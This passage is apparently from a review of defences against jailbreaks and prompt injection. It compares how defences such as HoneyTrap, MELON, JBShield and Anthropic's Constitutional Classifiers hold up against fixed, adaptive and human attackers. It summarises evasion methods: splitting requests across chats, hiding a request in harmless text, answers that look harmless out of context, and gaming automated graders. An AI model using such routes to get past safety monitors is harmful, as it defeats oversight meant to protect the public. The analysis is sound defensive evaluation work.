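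*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a more openly deceptive approach. When the system suspects an attack, one component delays the reply and another gives an answer that sounds promising but is useless. A third component records the attacker's tactics, and a fourth coordinates the response. On 100 prewritten attack dialogues, average ASR was between 5.7% and 14.0% on four older models, lower than with any of the four other defences tested. The researchers also report an "adaptive" test, but it uses single prompts written in advance, not an attacker that responds to the defence.

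A serious drawback of HoneyTrap is that a legitimate user it mistakes for an attacker may trust its deliberately useless answer. A user who receives an ordinary refusal can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. The researchers rated HoneyTrap's replies in 100 harmless conversations and found them generally helpful, but most of these conversations involved everyday tasks such as writing, mathematics and coding. Testing it on harmless conversations about sensitive subjects, like those in MTID, would show how often it misleads legitimate users.

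## What tests against adaptive attackers have shown

Researchers use the term "adaptive attacker" both for a simple program that rewords a message after a refusal and for a group of experts who have studied the defence for weeks. Readers can therefore learn little from the term about how hard anyone tried to break a defence.

### Four grades of attacker

A *fixed attack* uses only messages written before the test begins, such as Chen and colleagues' multiple-choice items and MultiBreak's conversations. In a *reactive attack*, the attacker chooses each message after reading the model's last reply, as in Crescendo and X-Teaming. In a *tuned attack*, the attacker studies the defence or practises on the defended system, as Han and colleagues did when they trained an attacking model against each of their defended models. The most demanding tests use skilled people who have plenty of time and a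 reward for success.

Most published tests of multi-turn defences use reactive attacks, which need no knowledge of the defence. After a refusal, X-Teaming tries another approach, as it would with any model. It has no information about whether the refusal came from the model or a monitor, or how much of the conversation the monitor reads. A bookshop customer who rephrases a question after a refusal is reacting in the same way, whereas one who knows that the monitor reads each chat separately can ask about one alibi per chat and never be refused.

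Nasr and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks on a defence called MELON, which protects AI agents from *prompt injection*. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. With MELON protecting Llama 3.3 70B, a fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time. An automated search that used the defended system's responses succeeded 76% of the time, and 95% when it also had full access to the defence's paper and code.

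A tuned attack with very few attempts may do worse than a reactive one with thousands, so a higher grade does not guarantee a stronger attack. A test report therefore has to state how many attempts the attacker had, as well as what the attacker knew.

### Twelve defences and their published results

MELON was one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked. The others include safety prompts, models trained to resist attacks, and filters that screen what a model reads. Only two of the 12, RPO and circuit breakers, mainly target jailbreaks. RPO adds specially optimised text to the prompt, and the tuned attack succeeded against it 98% of the time. Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers, whose developers had reported 3.8%.

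The remaining ten defences target prompt injection. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a specially trained model, succeeded 96% of the time, up from a reported 2%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model, the automated search got past three of the four filters at least 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Data Sentinel missed almost no attacks in its developers' reported results, but it failed in every case in the new tests.

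None of the 12 defences trains a model to refuse harmful requests in a particular answer format or checks a whole conversation for signs of a jailbreak. StruQ uses structure to separate a user's instructions from untrusted data, which is a different problem. The study's results therefore apply to most defences against multiple-choice and multi-turn attacks only by analogy. Circuit breakers are an exception, because other teams have tested them on conversations and enforced formats and found weaknesses there too.

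The analogy is closest for defences that train a model on known attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that such training does not generalise, and that image recognition models have become meaningfully robust only when training kept generating new attacks against the current model. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning pilot and both methods called TRACE use fixed training prompts, so they may have this weakness. But Han and colleagues' method also used fixed attack prompts, and attackers trained against it succeeded at most 1% of the time on two models, so fixed training data is a reason to test a defence further but doesn't prove that it will fail.

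The study also included a competition with more than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes. They worked only on prompt injection, so the study has no human results for jailbreaks. In each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries, but this compares many people with a single run of a program. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%, only slightly more than the program.

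JBShield, a defence that examines a model's internal processing of a prompt, was reported to reduce the success rates of some attacks on Llama 3 8B to 0%. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) tuned an attack to avoid its detector and succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations. They then designed a replacement defence and attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded only 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. This is a better test than most new defences receive, but the same two researchers built both the defence and the attack, so another team might find something they missed. The attacks also used single prompts, so the results don't show how well the defence handles multi-turn jailbreaks.

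### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-tested defence in commercial use is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that monitors its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version. The developers write a *constitution*, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses the list to generate example requests and answers, which the developers vary by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak styles. They then train two classifiers on the resulting examples. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway through.

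Anthropic offered outside testers up to $15,000 to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a subject. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None of the reported jailbreaks got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail given by a model without safeguards, but nine did so for more than six questions.

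However, the prototype refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, which would make it unusable. A later version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The human testers never attacked this later version, so the thousands of hours of human testing and the low refusal rate are results for two different systems, although short summaries often report them together.

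A public demonstration in February 2025 filled part of this gap. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post that accompanies the paper, 339 people passed at least one of eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and together spent about 3,700 hours on the test. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did so in the next two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. The task was easier than a real attack because participants got immediate feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout, but the one-week limit made it harder.

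Counting only universal jailbreaks also sets a high bar for the attacker. Willison objected that a method that works on some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic's reason for the stricter count is that making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with most of them. In a simplified model, Sharma and colleagues give the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. The chance of detailed answers to all ten steps of a process would then be

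0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%

This assumes the steps are independent, but a method that works on one question probably makes success on similar questions more likely. The model also fits a novice much better than someone who is missing only one fact, so Willison's objection is strongest for attackers who already have some expertise.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further tests that found two weaknesses in the original design. Some attacks scattered a request through a longer harmless text, so the input classifier missed it. In others, Claude wrote an answer that looked harmless without the question, so the output classifier missed it. Both resemble problems with structured prompts, where an answer's meaning can depend entirely on the prompt.

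The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This cost about 50% more to run, so they put a cheaper monitor in front of it. In the final system, this first monitor is a *linear probe*, a simple calculation on the activations that Claude already produces while answering. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

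final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of the probe and the classifier overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers, and that combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone.

The table compares four versions and shows the computing power each uses relative to the original design. A serious breach is a method that got the model to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

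| System | Testers' queries | Serious breaches | Breaches per 100,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

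The reduction in computation is very clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because breaches are so rare. The first and last systems had 14 breaches between them, and the last received 22% of their combined queries. If the two were equally robust, the last would still have had at most one breach about 15% of the time. The three systems that read the answer in context had eight breaches in 993,000 queries combined. By the same calculation, chance alone would produce a result at least this good about 4% of the time. That is reasonable evidence for judging answers in context, but it does not show that the newest version is the strongest. The reward rules and some of the questions also changed between tests.

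The improvement in the refusal rate also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but in their own tests the original design refused only 0.073% of requests, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. A rate of 0.05% is still very low, at one request in 2,000. Even so, if one request in 10,000 were an attack and the system caught every one, only a fifth of the requests it flagged would be attacks.

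Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one serious breach took its finder 30 hours, and no method produced answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. Testers in the reward programme for the version with two exchange classifiers also found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. Paid testers can therefore miss jailbreaks that a more determined group could find, and this may also be true of the final system.

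These tests are much more demanding than those of most research defences, but Anthropic ran them and graded the results. Cunningham and colleagues thank government institutes in Britain and the United States and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions, but don't report separate results for each. The tests also cover only CBRN weapons, a subject where a developer can accept blocking some legitimate questions and where harmful answers contain distinctive technical content. Fraud and harassment may be harder to separate from ordinary requests.

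The main results do not separate structured prompts or multi-turn attacks from other methods. Sharma and colleagues' testers did try gradual escalation and splitting a task into harmless-looking parts, so the system has faced skilled multi-turn attackers. The results do not show how the system would handle a forced choice answered with a single letter.

Developers also describe their safeguards in *system cards*, the documents they publish about a model's capabilities and safety tests. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's cards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent describe another two-stage monitor. The first stage looks for high-risk topics such as biology and sends only that content to a classifier that needs more compute. A topic filter could work well on multiple-choice questions, which usually state their subject openly, but the subject of a conversation split into small steps may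 not be clear until late. A description of the monitor isn't enough to tell how well it handles either case. A useful card would give separate attack success rates for single requests, conversations and structured prompts, and state the number of attempts, the judge, and what the attackers knew about the defence.

### False confidence from judges

A judge's false alarms make a defence look worse than it is, but its misses are more dangerous because they make a weak defence look strong. Suppose half of attacks succeed with or without a defence, but the defence makes the successful answers vaguer or more disguised. If the judge recognises 90% of the plain harmful answers and 30% of the disguised ones, with no false alarms, the measured attack success rate falls by two-thirds, from 45% to 15%, even though the defence has not stopped any attacks.

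Sharma and colleagues reduced this risk in their automated tests by having a model convert encoded answers into plain English before grading. In the public demonstration, the automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% for one question. Anthropic later found that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. This error rate is small, but when a test is meant to find even one success among thousands of attempts, a single wrong grade can cause it to miss that success.

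The rule for counting an attack as successful can have a similar effect. When Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, they counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the answer at any point. They acknowledge that this may understate the attacks' success rate, presumably because a user could already have read something harmful by then. In the 2025 tests, the classifier worked correctly, but a software fault let participants receive up to 128 tokens after it had detected harm.

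Testers can also exploit the grader. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, it checked answers for key points from an unprotected model's response. Many of the most successful attacks used harmless-sounding paraphrases or very long answers, which scored well without necessarily giving the same help, and this made the defence look weaker. Nasr and colleagues saw an automated attacker learn to raise its score by repeating a phrase, and they checked their reported attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

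In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate manipulation more broadly, testing 15 attacks on language models that grade answers. The judges remained easy to manipulate, and the results depended heavily on which model did the judging and how its instructions were worded. These judges graded the quality of translations, code and other answers, so the findings apply to judges of harm only by analogy. D-Judge, which relies on misleading automated judges of harm, provides more direct evidence.

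A developer can cause the same problem by accident. If a team tries many versions of a defence and keeps the one with the lowest measured ASR, it may select the version whose harmful answers the judge misses most often. People could check for this by reading a random sample of the answers the judge marked as failed attacks, as well as those it marked as successful ones. They would need to do this separately for each defence, because a judge that was accurate on the undefended model may not be accurate on the defended one.

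### How well each defence has been tested

The table lists the strongest kind of attack used in published tests of each main defence. "None known" in the last column means there is no known test by a team other than the developers. The refusal rates come from very different sets of harmless requests, so they cannot be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Strongest attacker | Human testers | Sample size | Harmless requests refused | Independent test |
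|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal option | Fixed | No | 300 items, six models | Not reported | None known |
| Safety instruction in the system prompt | Fixed | No | 300 items, one model | Not reported | None known |
| Format-aware refusal training | Fixed | No | 60 items, one model | 0 of 60 | None known |
| On-policy consistency training | Tuned | No | 100 requests, three models | Unclear | None known |
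| Refusing partway through an answer (DeRTa) | Skilled people | Yes | 240 requests | Unclear | Yes |
| Training to reason about safety (Reasoning-to-Defend) | Fixed | No | 100 requests, six models | Unclear | None known |
| Checking the output specification | Tuned | No | One request set for the joint check | Unclear | None known |
| Training to write decoy code | Fixed | No | Three models | Unclear | None known |
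| Circuit breakers | Tuned; skilled people | Yes | 240 requests in the human test | Unclear | Yes |
| JBShield | Tuned | No | Five configurations, one model | Unclear | Yes |
| TRACE, trained on conversations | Reactive | No | 120 harmful aims | 6.7% not fully answered | None known |
| TRACE, trained on single requests | Reactive | No | Seven multi-turn attacks | 17.2% | None known |
| X-Guard | Reactive | No | 120 harmful aims | 12.5% not fully answered | Yes |
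| Red-Queen-Guard | Reactive | No | 120 harmful aims | 21.2% not fully answered | Yes |
| STAIR | Reactive | No | 120 harmful aims | 46.9% not fully answered | Yes |
| Neural barrier function (NBF) | Reactive | No | 159 requests in one test | Unclear | Yes |
| Hierarchical classifier | Fixed | No | 14,038 conversations | 2.8% | None known |
| THRD | Reactive | No | HarmBench requests, two models | 12.4% and 18.8% | None known |
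| TurnGate | Reactive, including to blocks | No | Goals not used in training | 16.6% of conversations | None known |
| D-Judge | Reactive, with some tuning | No | 159 requests | Rewrites answers instead of refusing | None known |
| HoneyTrap | Fixed | No | 100 attack dialogues | Unclear | None known |
| Constitutional Classifiers, prototype | Skilled people | 183 active | Ten questions | About 44% of all traffic refused | None known |
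| Constitutional Classifiers, final 2026 system | Skilled people | Yes, 1,736 hours | Eight questions, 198,000 queries | 0.05% of all traffic refused | None known |

Defences for multiple-choice prompts have been tested only against fixed attacks. This is a serious gap because tuning an attack against them should be easy, for example by leaving out the refusal option. Multi-turn defences have been tested somewhat better, since most have faced attacks that adapt to the model's replies. But nobody appears to have offered skilled people a reward for breaking TRACE, THRD or TurnGate.

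The independent tests also tend to be less favourable. NBF, JBShield and circuit breakers each did much worse in at least one test by another team than in their best published results. A defence that hasn't had such a test wouldn't necessarily fail one. Other researchers may choose to attack defences that already look vulnerable, and they may not set up a method as well as its developers would.

The sample sizes in the table also do not show how the results would change with repeated attempts. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, ran 100 plain harmful prompts from JailbreakBench repeatedly on GPT-4o mini and found that nearly all of them produced the same refusal behaviour, so extra runs added little for plain requests to that model. Jailbreak prompts may behave differently because they often push a model close to the point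 where it complies, so researchers should repeat at least some of them before relying on a single run.

### Whether a partial defence raises the attacker's cost

A defence that skilled attackers can beat may still be worth having if it slows them down and stops casual attackers. Nasr and colleagues accept this argument for filters, which they consider useful as part of a larger defence. Their results also show roughly how much more effort attackers need. The table gives their figures for prompt injection on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The median covers only the cases where the search succeeded within 800 queries, so it understates how many queries the harder cases need.

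| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Automated search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74.2% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75.3% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73.2% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 57.7% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72.2% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 58.8% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39.2% |
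| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39.2% |

MELON and PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, so they would probably block people who copy an old attack from the internet. Against the search, MELON raised the median number of queries needed from 13 to 20, and PIGuard raised it to 46, which are small increases for an automated program. PIGuard also cut the number of ordinary tasks that the agent completed by almost half. The choice of model mattered as much as most of the added defences. With no added defence, the search succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-5 Mini and needed a median of 58 queries.

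There is better evidence that Constitutional Classifiers make attacks take more effort. A skilled tester needed 30 hours to find the one serious breach of the final system, and most testers found none. Getting past the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks, which disguise requests and answers, to difficult but harmless science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without either attack, but only 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A novice who can't tell which answers are wrong would gain much less from such an attack. But the difference between the two results suggests that other attacks could preserve more of the model's ability.

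The cost of finding an attack also matters less if the attacker can use it many times:

cost per harmful answer = cost of finding the attack / number of answers it provides + cost of each use

If an attack takes 30 hours to find but works 1,000 times before the developer blocks it, the search adds less than two minutes to each answer, compared with 30 hours if it works only once. Attackers can also share a working method with people who could never have found it. Universal jailbreaks are therefore especially valuable to attackers, and a defence that makes attacks harder to find also needs a developer who can detect a successful method and block it quickly.

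To show that a partial defence makes attacks take more time, money or queries, researchers would need to give the defended and undefended systems to similar groups of attackers and record how much of each a group needs for its first success. They would also need to count the effort of attackers who fail, because an average over successful attackers leaves out most of the effort. They would then reuse each working attack on new requests, from new accounts and after the developer's next update, and try attacks prepared on a different model. People with relevant expertise would need to check whether the answers were correct and complete enough to use. Researchers should report results separately for novices and experts, since a defence that delays a novice for months may delay an expert for only an afternoon.
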